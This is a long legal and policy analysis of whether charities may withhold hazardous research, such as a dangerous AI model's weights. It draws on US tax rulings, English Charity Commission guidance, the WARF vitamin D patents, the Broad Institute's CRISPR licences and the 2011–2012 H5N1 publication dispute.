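This case supports a charity that gives a restricted model to selected firms and can show that the public gains from their work. It supports permanent secrecy much less, because the public benefit came entirely from sponsors using the research. The ruling is also narrower than it may appear, since Judge Sachs held that private research qualifies "at least when" its purpose is to aid industry in a particular area. The regulation lists attracting industry to an area as a public benefit but does not list protecting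 water supplies or hospitals. An AI charity would therefore have to persuade a court that such protection benefits the public just as clearly, which should not be difficult.

The institute lost on two activities that resemble selling access to a model. It had developed a solid lubricant for the space programme and later charged companies to apply it to their parts. It also rented out time on its IBM computer. The judge held that neither service was research, even though the lubricant had come from research, and found no evidence that either contributed to further discoveries. The income was therefore taxable. If a charity charged approved customers to use its restricted model, that income would probably be taxable too, unless the charity could show that their use contributed importantly to its own research.

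There is also some doubt about whether building a model counts as research. The regulation excludes work that businesses do routinely, such as ordinary product testing and equipment design. Judge Sachs interpreted this exclusion narrowly, so that developing prototypes still counted as research. A model with abilities that no earlier model had is much like a prototype, but the IRS may be less willing to treat ordinary software as research. According to a summary of *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), the IRS refused exemption to an organisation that made software for researchers, partly because it considered the work routine product development and partly because users could keep their results private.

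### Research done for a government

The regulation does not require an organisation to publish research it does for the federal government, a state or a local authority. A nonprofit can therefore do classified research under a government contract and still count as serving the public for tax purposes. Government research can make up most of a nonprofit's work. About 75% of the Midwest Research Institute's projects were for government bodies, and the lawsuit concerned only the private ones. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 54-73* (1954), income from research for federal or state government also does not count as unrelated business income.

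The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965) concerned a social science organisation with government contracts, and treated research for government as "presumed" to be in the public interest. But government agencies had cleared more than 90% of the material in the organisation's reports for public release, and the organisation also ran seminars and sent documents to libraries. The ruling therefore did not apply the presumption to wholly secret work. The regulation itself supports classified research more strongly, because it does not require that research for government eventually be made public.

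The regulation does not explain why secrecy is acceptable for a government but not for a company. A likely reason is that a government is supposed to act for the public and answers to it through elections and courts, while a company answers to its owners. If so, the law relies on the agency to turn the research into a public benefit and does not require the charity to prove that the agency will do so.

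An American charity that gives its model only to a state agency has a good chance of benefiting from this rule if it arranges the transfer carefully. The regulation covers research "performed for" a government, which fits a model that an agency commissioned much better than one that a charity built on its own initiative and handed over afterwards. It also covers only American governments, so giving a model to the British government would not qualify on this ground. The rule about retained formulae applies to the organisation as a whole, so a charity that gave an agency a copy of the weights and kept control of the original might still have to explain why nobody else could use it.

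### The English duty to share useful knowledge

English law reaches a similar position without a list of approved ways to serve the public or a special category for government work. The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions* derives three conditions from the court decisions in *Re Besterman* and in *Re Hopkins*, a case about money left to search for evidence that Francis Bacon wrote the plays attributed to Shakespeare. The subject must be useful to study, the charity must intend to disseminate the knowledge it gains, and the research must benefit the public or a section of it. The research does not have to prove its hypothesis right.

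The Commission presents sharing useful knowledge as a legal requirement rather than good practice. If a charity neither publishes nor applies its results, or shares them so narrowly that the public gains nothing, the research "cannot be regarded as a charitable activity". The charity may then do the research only to raise funds. Unlike the American ruling's conclusion, the Commission's statement is not limited to secrecy for business reasons, so on its face it covers a charity that keeps a model secret because the model is dangerous.

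The Commission is much more flexible about how a charity disseminates knowledge. It accepts teaching, papers, books and licences for others to use the results. In some circumstances registering a patent is enough, whereas the IRS requires more disclosure than a patent provides. The Commission also accepts practical application as a form of dissemination if it is for the public benefit, particularly when the charity's aims go beyond education. One of its examples is an invention that leads to new medical treatments. By the same reasoning, a charity could share the benefit of its research without releasing its model by using the model to find flaws in hospital software and sending the fixes to the manufacturers.

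The guidance also lets a charity limit access to people with sufficient reason to study the material, through universities and other research establishments. The charity should still catalogue the material and make its existence publicly known. The Commission was writing about results that interest few people rather than dangerous ones, so the passage does not directly authorise vetted access to a hazardous model. Still, if trustees may turn away people who have no serious reason to read an obscure archive, they have at least as good a case for turning away people who have no good reason to use a dangerous model. They would still have to disclose that the model exists.

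Timing is also flexible. When a charity works with a commercial sponsor, the Commission expects it to share the results within the normal academic timetable, usually six months after the research ends or produces something of value. The longer the delay beyond six months, the heavier the charity's burden to show that the delay is reasonable. A laboratory could meet that burden if it needed a year to build safeguards and recorded what it did in that time, but not if it simply let the year pass.

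The guidance does not deal with knowledge that is both useful and harmful. It requires charities to disseminate useful knowledge, and elsewhere it says that the benefit of research must be balanced against any harm. These requirements are compatible if trustees may choose the form of dissemination that does the least harm, which fits the Commission's "broad view" of what is adequate. They are much harder to reconcile if trustees want to disseminate nothing, because there is nearly always something they can safely share, even if only a warning.

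The Charity Commission published the guidance in June 2009 (Taxation, 2009), and it is still current. The Commission later revised it to refer to the Charities Act 2011, and in November 2026 still listed it as applying to England and Wales, with no notice of withdrawal. Some details are out of date. The Office for Students has replaced the funding council named in the guidance as the main regulator of English universities, as Research Professional News reported in *Academic says universities regulated by Office for Students face laxer rules*. But universities still use the criteria. Imperial College London tells its researchers that their work must meet them to count as charitable, whoever pays for it.

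The Commission wrote the guidance for universities and colleges, so an independent AI laboratory would not be bound to follow it in every detail. But the court decisions it is based on are not limited to universities, so an AI charity whose purpose is to advance education or knowledge through research would have to satisfy the same three conditions.

### Three choices for a hazardous model

Suppose a charity uses donations to train a model for studying how AI systems find software flaws. Its staff discover that the model can disable the control systems of a water treatment plant. The board could keep both the model and the findings secret, publish the findings but withhold the weights, or give the model to a government.

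Keeping the model secret is the weakest choice in both countries. In the United States, the charity has not made its results available, worked for a government or published anything. It could argue that the research was still directed toward benefiting the public, since the regulation's list of examples is not exhaustive. But nobody uses the results here, unlike in the Midwest case. The charity could also describe its work as testing for public safety, although a safety test does little for the public if nobody hears the result. The practical risk is small unless the model is most of what the charity has produced. In that case, the charity could stop qualifying as a scientific organisation.

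In England, much depends on what the board intended when the work began. If the board meant to publish and then discovered the danger, it was entitled to start the research, and holding back later is a decision about how to carry out the charity's purpose. The charity must still share the useful knowledge it gained. If the board planned from the beginning to keep everything secret, the project was never charitable research. It was not fundraising either, since a secret model brings in no money, so the trustees would have no proper basis for spending the charity's funds on it.

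Publishing the findings and withholding only the weights is much safer. If the charity built the model only to study how AI finds flaws, a thorough paper can disclose substantially all the useful results and so pass the American publication test. A paper is less likely to be enough if the model was itself the aim. The IRS accepted a similar arrangement in a case described in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Says Research Charity Will Keep Its Tax Exemption*. The charity published two journal papers about research for a corporate sponsor. Federal regulations allowed the sponsor to keep the intellectual property, and the IRS found no sign of unreasonable delay in publishing.

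In that case, however, the sponsor could keep the rights. The rule about retained patents and formulae applies when the charity itself keeps them. Oddly, a charity that keeps dangerous weights to protect the public may therefore face more legal risk than one that assigns them to a company. The charity could reduce this risk by offering access to anyone who meets published safety conditions and arguing that this is "nondiscriminatory", which this part of the regulation does not define. Nonprofits that license patents only to selected users face a related question.

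The English rules suit this choice better. Publishing a paper is ordinary dissemination, and the charity can justify leaving out hazardous detail if readers still learn something useful. The charity can also list the model in a public catalogue and let researchers with a sufficient reason apply to study it. If the board also uses the model to help water companies repair their systems, that is practical application, which would carry the most weight if the charity's purposes include protecting the public as well as educating it.

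The two countries differ most when a charity hands the model to a government. The American charity trained the model with donations, not under a government contract, so it cannot easily argue that it performed the research for a government. It could ask a federal agency to commission further work on the model, and that work would qualify even if all of it were classified. For the model it has already built, the charity has a better argument under the exception for exclusive rights, especially if the agency operates or protects water systems and no other user could be trusted with the weights.

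The English trustees would have to show what the public gains from the transfer. If the agency uses the model to find and repair flaws in water treatment plants, the trustees can rely on practical application. If the agency keeps the model for attacks on other countries, a charity for education or computer safety would struggle to connect that use with its purpose. A charity that promotes the efficiency of the armed forces, which is also on Parliament's list of charitable purposes, would have less difficulty. The Commission also requires charities that work with government to stay politically neutral, and their trustees must base decisions on the charity's purposes rather than government policy.

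When a charity lets a company use its discoveries for less than market value, the Commission expects an enforceable agreement that the company will use them to further the charity's aims. Trustees would be wise to ask a government agency for similar terms, including some account of what it does with the model. The agency may refuse on national security grounds, which would leave the trustees with little evidence that anyone had benefited.

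## Nonprofit patents used to restrict a technology

A patent lets an inventor forbid everyone else to make, use or sell an invention for a limited term, in return for publishing a description of it. In the United States the term used to run for 17 years from the grant, and now generally ends 20 years after the application. After that, anyone may use the invention. A charity that owns a patent can therefore restrict what people do with a discovery while publishing all it knows, which avoids most of the legal problems of secret research.

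Nonprofits have used their patents to keep vitamin D out of margarine and a hazardous form of gene editing out of farming. One biologist proposed using patents to make other scientists reveal their plans.

### Vitamin D and margarine

In 1924 Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, reported that ultraviolet light could enable certain fats to prevent rickets, a disease that deforms children's bones. The light was producing vitamin D. According to *Patenting University Research* (Apple, 1989), Steenbock had asked a journal to hold back the article while he applied for a patent, but released it early because a former colleague warned him that a "pirate" was doing similar work.

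Steenbock said he wanted the patent to protect the public. Stephen Babcock, an older colleague, had refused to patent his test for the butterfat in milk so that anyone could make the equipment. Manufacturers then sold badly calibrated copies, and the test fell into disuse until states set up laboratories to check the equipment. Steenbock's discovery soon attracted similar sellers, including a Chicago firm that sold "Bottled Sunshine", supposedly olive oil exposed to ultraviolet rays, for $1.25 a bottle.

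The university's governing board was slow to take on the patents, so in 1925 a group of alumni founded the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), a separate nonprofit, to manage them. WARF invested the royalties and used the income to fund research at the university. It gave Quaker Oats exclusive use of the process for its products until 1940, and in 1929 it licensed five drug companies. Steenbock told another drug company that five could meet the demand and that supervising their quality was relatively simple. He and WARF tested samples bought in drugstores and checked the licensees' advertising. Palmer (1957), in *Patents and Nonprofit Research*, counted nearly 500 licences under the vitamin D patents. According to WARF's *Get the Sunshine In*, WARF turned away makers of chewing gum, tobacco, beer and bed sheets, who wanted vitamin D only for advertising.

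WARF could defend most of these restrictions as protection against fraud or poor quality, but it refused to license the process for margarine to protect Wisconsin's dairy farmers. Margarine was a cheap substitute for butter and lacked butter's vitamin D. Steenbock accepted that, on humanitarian grounds, a process that improved food should carry no restrictions. But he thought that better margarine would threaten the farmers and might turn them against the university's research.

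F. B. Morrison, a professor who generally opposed university patents, made the best argument for the refusal. He wrote in 1925 that the university would fail in its duty by refusing if licensing margarine were the only way to relieve suffering, but that people could get the vitamin from other sources. At the time, the main alternative was fish oil, which many people disliked. WARF continued to refuse margarine licenses for years, except in Britain, where food regulators required them, and during a wartime butter shortage in 1942.

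### The Ninth Circuit's opinions

WARF sued Vitamin Technologists for using the process without a licence. A federal trial court in California upheld the patents in 1941 and ordered the company to stop. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which held the patents invalid in 1943 because irradiation was a natural process. The court soon withdrew that ruling.

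The Ninth Circuit issued a new opinion in November 1944, which appears with a later one in *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (1945). Although neither side had argued the point, Judge Denman objected that some of WARF's licences excluded margarine, which he called "the butter of the poor". WARF's own business manager had testified that rickets was most common among the poor. In a 1908 case about paper bags, the Supreme Court had allowed an owner to enforce a patent it was not using, but had left open whether the public interest might sometimes require a different result. Courts had since refused to help patent owners who used their patents to control prices, and Denman thought it "strongly arguable" that withholding a remedy for rickets was much worse for the public. He did not decide the question, and referred it to the Attorney General. Judge Healy agreed with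 the result but thought the court should have kept to the issues the lawyers had presented.

The court decided the case by holding the patents invalid. Farmers had always cured hay in the sun, and coconut growers had dried coconut meat the same way. Both practices produce vitamin D, so in the court's view Steenbock had explained an old process rather than invented a new one. The first two patents also did not clearly define how much light exposure they covered. The third patent covered irradiated yeast, which Steenbock had produced by 1924 but did not properly claim until 1932. The court held that this delay had unfairly postponed the date when the public could use the invention freely.

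WARF asked for a rehearing and a chance to present evidence to justify its policy on margarine. One of its trustees swore that Steenbock had handed over the patents on condition that WARF would not license them for margarine without the consent of the university's president. The trustee said the reason was that university staff had feared manufacturers would falsely claim margarine was as effective as butter.

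In January 1945 the judges rejected this explanation. WARF already supervised its licensees' advertising, and it did not claim that responsible margarine makers were more likely to lie than anyone else. The university's presidents were not scientists, and they depended on funds from a state legislature that had petitioned Congress to ban margarine. All three judges now found the refusal "unwarranted and against the public interest". They added that the refusal justified denying WARF both an injunction (an order to stop using the process) and an account of the infringer's profits. But they thought a ruling that the patents were invalid served the public better.

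This second opinion is stronger authority than the first because the judges called their conclusion about remedies a holding. But the result did not depend on that conclusion, since WARF had no valid patent to enforce. A later court could follow the conclusion as an additional reason for the decision or treat it as unnecessary to the decision. *After eBay, Inc. v. MercExchange* (Chao, 2008) lists the case among those in which the public interest justified refusing an injunction.

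The judges were right to doubt WARF's explanation. According to WARF's own history, almost everyone involved in 1925 thought fortified margarine would weaken the market for Wisconsin butter. The judges gave less support for their account of the harm. They did not estimate how many children had gone without vitamin D because of the policy, and WARF's *Agreeing to Disagree* points out that by the 1940s people could buy synthetic vitamin D made without Steenbock's process.

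The main patent expired in August 1945, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. In 1946 WARF settled with the government, admitting no wrongdoing and dedicating the three remaining patents to the public. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on WARF's duties as a nonprofit, so the case does not show that an unjustified restriction breaches such a duty. But a court examining a restriction may consider the same things those judges did, which were who went without because of it, whether the stated reason applied equally to WARF's licensees, and whether whoever controlled the decision had a reason to favour someone else.

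### The Broad Institute's licences

The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research centre linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard, owns patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. In September 2016 it licensed the technology to Monsanto for engineering crops. Rozen explained the terms on the institute's behalf in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*.

Companies that take an agricultural licence may not use the technology for gene drives, which spread a new gene rapidly through a whole species in the wild. Rozen acknowledged that a gene drive might stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria, but warned that it could also disrupt ecosystems. Companies also may not create plants with sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. The Broad supported a moratorium on such seeds that the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity had recommended in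 2000. The ban does not apply to plants that are naturally sterile. Because smoking harms health, companies may modify tobacco only for research not aimed at selling tobacco, or to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins.

The Broad Institute also bars its biomedical licensees from editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. Its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* sets the test as whether a use would be "socially irresponsible", judged by current science and the consensus of society.

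Of these bans, the one on gene drives is most like withholding a dangerous AI model, because an accident could affect people who had no say in the experiment. The ban on sterile seeds protects farmers from a seller's market power rather than from physical danger. But all the bans apply to certain uses, whoever the user is, whereas WARF excluded a whole industry because it competed with another. The Broad also grants companies nonexclusive licenses and lets academic and nonprofit researchers use its tools for free, so the tax rule on retained patents is unlikely to cause it difficulty.

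The Broad has to enforce these terms. If a company broke them, the institute could sue for breach of contract or patent infringement, but a farmer or conservation group would normally have no right to sue under a licence it had not signed. Federal agencies also regulate many of the same activities, but Rozen said the Broad still thought it important to write explicit restrictions into its licences.

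A patent owner can restrict only what its own patents cover. The University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Vienna also claimed rights in CRISPR, so a company that disliked the Broad's terms might have looked for a licence elsewhere. The Broad and the seed company DuPont Pioneer, which controlled access to some of the rival patents, later agreed to license their rights jointly. According to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*, the joint licence keeps the bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco for human use.

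### Esvelt's plan to force disclosure

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped develop gene drives based on CRISPR, wanted to use patents to make research more open. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive passes to more of them, so it can spread even if it does not help the animals reproduce. In principle, a few escaped animals could alter a wild population.

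According to MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016), Esvelt designed a gene drive in 2014, mostly on paper, and filed for a patent. A few months later, a laboratory in California independently had the same idea and used it to turn fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls. This worried Esvelt, who imagined "a wave of yellow flies spreading across the country" and destroying public trust in scientists.

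In October 2016 Esvelt proposed using patents to make university scientists disclose their plans before any gene-drive experiment and follow safety procedures that he and other scientists had agreed on the year before. Anyone who refused would have to work on something else. Esvelt was a co-author of Harvard's patent application on gene drives, and he was talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about also using the universities' basic CRISPR patents. He compared the plan to "copyleft", in which software developers use copyright to keep their code open.

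Esvelt followed his own rule in a project to make mice resistant to Lyme disease. Before starting laboratory work, he published the designs and held meetings on the two islands where he hoped to test them. Writing for Healio (2018), he argued that secrecy does less harm in medical research because patients can always decline a new treatment, while people who live among altered animals have no such choice.

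Apple mentions an earlier patent intended to force a debate. Patrick Kelly, a St. Louis attorney and engineer, patented a machine for keeping a severed head alive. He did not intend to build it, and wanted to stop anyone else from doing so without a full public debate.

The law professor Jacob Sherkow told MIT Technology Review that a patent owner can impose such conditions on licensees, but that Esvelt might have to sue people to make them take a licence. US patent owners traditionally do not enforce their rights against basic researchers, so these researchers can mostly ignore patents. Esvelt (2020) said in a presentation for the European Parliament that intellectual property was preventing for-profit use of gene drives, but he was still calling for a registry where scientists would share their proposals before starting experiments. The patents had apparently been more effective at keeping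 companies out than at getting laboratories to share their plans.

### Objections to private control

In all three examples, a private body makes decisions that might belong to a government. A. J. Glover, the editor of a dairy farming magazine, objected in 1925 that discoveries made with public money belonged to the public, and that a private corporation should not decide how people used them. The margarine dispute supports his objection because WARF in effect made food policy for the whole country.

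A patent owner can reply that it is filling a gap until the government acts. Steenbock wrote in 1936 that it had been proper for WARF to protect the public when officials had made no attempt to do so. By that reasoning, the owner has less claim to decide once regulators take over. The Broad imposed its bans alongside federal regulation, so it can rely less on this reply. It did publish its terms and reasons, so critics could challenge them, but they had no vote. Esvelt's registry would have gone further by requiring a local community to sponsor each project before it went ahead.

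Another weakness is that a patent expires whether or not the danger has passed. If gene drives are still unsafe when the Broad's patents run out, its licence terms will no longer prevent anyone from using them. But a fixed term gives legislators time to write rules, and it stops a private owner from controlling the technology's use for ever. Competitors can end that control sooner by developing alternatives. By 1942 Steenbock had concluded that refusing licences for margarine no longer protected butter, because other processes could supply vitamin D, sometimes more cheaply.

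Patents also do little to stop people who are willing to break the law. A patent did not stop every seller of fake vitamin D, and it would not stop a terrorist. Patents work best against companies that have money to lose and want to sell their products openly, so they are more effective against a company like Monsanto than against a careless laboratory.

A patent is now a less reliable way to forbid a use, even against companies. American courts once granted injunctions almost automatically to owners who proved infringement. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required owners to pass a four-part test. According to Dinwoodie and Dreyfuss, in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Law under TRIPS*, the owner must show that the injury is irreparable, that money cannot adequately remedy it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not be contrary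 to the public interest. Contreras and Maupin (2023), in *Unenjoined Infringement and Compulsory Licensing*, report that courts have since refused a substantial number of injunctions, typically letting the infringer continue if it pays a royalty.

A royalty is useless to an owner who wants nobody to use the invention. An owner trying to prevent an ecological disaster would have a better case for an injunction under this test than WARF had over margarine, because money could not repair the damage and the injunction would serve the public interest.

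The last objection is that a nonprofit may restrict a technology to make money. By the end of 1939 WARF had received $7,478,558 from its licences, of which about $760,000 went to Steenbock. In 1943, Time's *Storm Over Sunshine D* reported that the Justice Department accused WARF of keeping prices unreasonably high. The department cited vitamin D that cost 15 cents to make and sold for $3.35 to $10.80.

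WARF's supporters could answer in part that Steenbock had at first refused any share of the royalties and that the trustees had insisted he take 15% of the net income. George Haight, WARF's president, told Time that the foundation could have made millions within a couple of years by licensing dishonest products. WARF also gave up royalties by refusing to license margarine, so its motive there was to protect dairy farmers rather than to increase its own income.

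Commercial pressure gradually weakened WARF's standards, though. Steenbock had once ridiculed frivolous vitamin products, but by 1936 he saw no reason to refuse vitamin D for beer if the public wanted it. The Broad's bans may likewise cost it income, but it also has commercial interests. According to *LSPN Europe 2017* (2017), the Broad gave Editas Medicine the exclusive right to use CRISPR on chosen targets for genomic medicines, although other companies could later apply for genes that interested them. A nonprofit therefore needs to justify its ethical limits separately from its exclusive deals, even when both appear in the same set of licences.

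### Patents and secret model weights

An AI developer that restricts a model does much of what these patent owners did. It can choose its customers, supervise them and forbid certain uses, as Anthropic does with Claude. The Ninth Circuit's questions about margarine apply to those choices too. A developer that refused a model to hospitals while selling it to less careful firms would find it hard to justify the refusal by citing the model's danger.

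The comparison fails because developers usually keep the weights of their strongest models as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The owner does not have to publish it, and the legal protection lasts as long as the secrecy does, so the public gets neither the disclosure nor the expiry date that a patent owner gives in return for control. Scientists could read Steenbock's work and improve on it while WARF was still refusing licences, and by 1946 anyone could use his process without paying.

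Secrecy also makes it less likely that a court will review the restriction. WARF needed a court's help to stop Vitamin Technologists, so the judges had reason to ask whether its conduct deserved that help. Unless someone steals the weights, a developer can withhold a model without suing anyone. Those who object must therefore find a separate legal claim, such as breach of charitable duty, and have the right to bring it.

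A patent owner can stop someone who invents the same thing independently, as the California laboratory invented its gene drive, but the owner of a trade secret has no claim against a rival that trains a similar model by honest means. Withholding a model may therefore only delay its dangerous uses, and the delay may be much shorter than a patent's term.

An AI charity may still need to keep a model secret, rather than patent it, if the model could help one person attack many networks. A patent on its training method would have to describe the method well enough for other experts to use it, and attackers would not ask for a licence. Publication was fairly safe for Steenbock's lamp because one person who misused it could do only limited harm. Esvelt accepted the risk of publishing gene-drive designs because he thought secret experiments were more dangerous.

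Patent law requires every owner to disclose the invention and limits how long the patent lasts. A charity that keeps a model's weights secret could offer the public something similar by publishing its findings and setting a date to review the restriction. It would have to make these commitments voluntarily, and outsiders may be unable to enforce them unless the charity writes them into a contract or its governing document.

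## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 flu experiments

A charity that wants to publish its findings and withhold only the dangerous part has to be able to separate the two. In December 2011 the US government asked scientific journals to print the conclusions of two bird flu papers but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. By the following June the journals had printed both papers with their methods, partly because officials had found no workable way to send the details separately to the scientists who needed them.

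The scientists had a duty to the public because American taxpayers had paid for both projects and federal funders commonly urge researchers to publish. This duty was looser than one under charity law, which played no part in the dispute.

### Two decisions by the advisory board

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but is often fatal when it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all of these people had been in close contact with infected poultry. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily from person to person.

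The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, paid two teams to investigate. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to estimate how flu will behave in people.

Fouchier announced the Dutch result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to the American journal Science. Kawaoka submitted one to the British journal Nature. NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts. It then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts that advises the government. In 2005 the board had supported publishing research on the virus that caused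 the 1918 flu pandemic.

This time the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that could help someone "who would seek to do harm" repeat the work. It also wanted the authors to explain the possible health benefits and their safety precautions. The government agreed and passed on the nonbinding advice (NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper but still thought the recommendation was wrong, according to the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service (CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*).

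In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of flu and public health experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full. The authors presented unpublished data at the meeting and clarified some of their findings. NIH then asked them for revised manuscripts and sent these to the board, which met on 29 and 30 March.

The board now voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The board's test, set out in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant, near-term risk to public health, or the risk was so serious that no benefit could justify it.

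The majority thought the revised papers met neither condition. In its view, neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature suggested that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if it seemed to be withholding useful health information.

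The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared as harmful as the original strain, so the paper could enable misuse in the near term. They doubted the benefits would arrive as quickly, because the mutations found in the laboratory might not be the ones that arose in nature, and health agencies were poorly equipped to detect a dangerous strain before it spread.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what the virus could do and how soon the research would be useful. Both are questions of evidence, like those that decided the anti-vivisection case. The board's new evidence makes its reversal easier to defend, although some of it came from a classified briefing that outsiders could not check. The Congressional Research Service noted that the board did not say how much weight it gave each reason.

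NIH Director Francis Collins accepted the new advice, writing that the information "must be shared with those who are poised to realize the benefits" (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*, 2012). Nature published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

Even then, the board warned that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would help someone make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between mammals.

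### Why officials could not choose the readers

When the government asked for the cuts in December 2011, it promised to set up a secure way for people with "a legitimate need" to obtain the missing details. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes remarks in which the board's chair explained that the board did not intend to keep the details from those people. But no organisation existed to decide who qualified, send them the information and keep it secure.

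Experts also disagreed about how many people should receive the findings. Enemark (2017) reports in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that Fouchier estimated that more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts could receive them. The epidemiologists Michael Osterholm and Donald Henderson wanted to limit them to a small group already working in the WHO's flu network. A leak would be likely with a thousand recipients, but a short list might leave out a laboratory that later faced an outbreak.

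Export law made selective sharing harder. US export controls exempt "fundamental research" only if scientists ordinarily publish such work and share it widely. According to the Congressional Research Service, research loses the exemption if the government requires a national security review before publication. Scientists may then need a licence to send the information abroad or give it to a foreign colleague in the United States. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, an article about a later dispute over horsepox research, notes that these controls would have kept the H5N1 details from foreign public health partners. Many of the officials who most needed the details worked in countries where the virus was already circulating.

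Freedom-of-information law was an obstacle to any scheme run by the government. A federal agency must release its records to anyone who requests them unless a legal exemption applies. Because the papers were not classified, an agency that held the missing details would have needed another exemption to withhold them. Classifying the papers would have solved that problem but kept the details from most foreign health officials.

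An international agreement also made it harder to withhold the results. Under the 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of flu viruses and expect to share in the benefits of research on them. Some of the countries that supplied samples were poor and had no advanced laboratories. If they believed that richer countries were withholding the results, they might stop sending samples, and everyone would know less about the virus. The WHO raised this concern within days of the American request.

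The journals would not withhold details indefinitely while the government worked on these problems. Bruce Alberts, the editor of Science, said it would publish in full by default if no system existed to get the information to the scientists and officials who needed it. Nature commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Nature's editors then decided never again to consider removing key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers. The government had no power to overrule either journal.

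Enemark later proposed a permit that would let European scientists send sensitive findings to named recipients abroad. A journal would first confirm the quality of the research. If the government still thought publication was too dangerous, the scientists would list the people who needed the findings for public health, and the government would authorise the transfer. It would also send the findings to every country that had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

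This would address the complaint that responsible researchers were being shut out, but Enemark accepted that recipients could pass the findings on. Sending them to so many governments would also weaken the protection considerably. Later schemes gave vetted users access to hazardous data, but in 2012 officials would have had to create one while holding up two finished papers.

An AI developer that runs a restricted model on its own computers has more control than a journal, because it can monitor approved users and end their access, while a journal cannot withdraw a method that readers have already learned. The developer loses most of this control if it gives users the model weights. In either case, someone has to choose the users, which is much easier to arrange before the model is finished.

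### Disease surveillance and the risk of misuse

Supporters of publication thought the papers would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Fouchier argued that if health workers recognised a dangerous virus in the wild, they could try to eradicate it before it spread. If that failed, he said, scientists would already have tested vaccines and drugs, which could save months. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control said it would advocate open publication, while recognising the risks (ECDC's *Laboratory-created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets*, 2012).

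The virologist Vincent Racaniello objected to letting officials choose the readers. In comments published in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), he argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh look at a problem. A list of established experts would leave them out, because nobody could identify them in advance. The same objection applies to vetted access to an AI model, particularly if its uses are still unclear.

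Opponents feared that the papers would help someone make a weapon. Osterholm, a member of the board, did not want to "give bad guys a road map". Others worried more about accidents. Even if the Rotterdam laboratory was safe, less careful laboratories might repeat the experiment and let the virus escape. Enemark cites Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani's estimate that the chance of a scientist somewhere becoming accidentally infected approaches 20% over ten years.

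Fouchier and two colleagues replied that publication would not help attackers because other scientists had already published the methods for making similar viruses. Enemark was not convinced, because a single clear account saves readers the time and skill needed to assemble scattered information. But a laboratory needs more than a written method. Enemark also cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that a team's organisation and management greatly affect whether it can use what it has learned.

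Opponents also questioned the benefits. Paul Keim, the board's chair, had no confidence that health agencies could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, and thought existing vaccines and drugs were inadequate. If he was right, warnings based on the research might achieve little until governments improved their defences. But that is also a reason to improve them, and researchers could still use the findings in the meantime.

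Nobody could calculate which risk was greater, because there was little data on how likely an attack or an early warning was, and no common measure for comparing national security with scientific knowledge. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, thought that scientists who wanted to publish should have to show convincingly that the risk was insignificant. Johannes Rath preferred a test of proportionality, which allows a restriction only if it gives the public some real protection and is the least intrusive way to do so.

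Rath's test is closer to how the English tribunal treated private schools, where the critics had to prove the harm. Under it, a developer would have to explain why a shorter delay, a safer version or a wider group of approved users would not be enough. Imperiale's test would make withholding a model much easier to defend, because the developer could rely on uncertainty about the model's dangers.

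The scientists also had a personal interest in publishing, because a paper in Science or Nature helps a researcher's career. Enemark warned that this interest could make publication seem more beneficial than it was. An AI company that sells access to a restricted model may have the opposite incentive, since secrecy can protect its lead over competitors. Either interest is a good reason to have someone else review the decision.

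### Fouchier's challenge to the export licence

After the American government gave its approval, Dutch officials still wanted a say in whether Fouchier could publish. According to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), they saw an export licence as their only instrument. A 2009 European Union regulation required a licence to send certain "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civil and military uses, outside the EU. It covered technical information as well as goods, and its list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. European officials had never before required a licence for a scientific manuscript.

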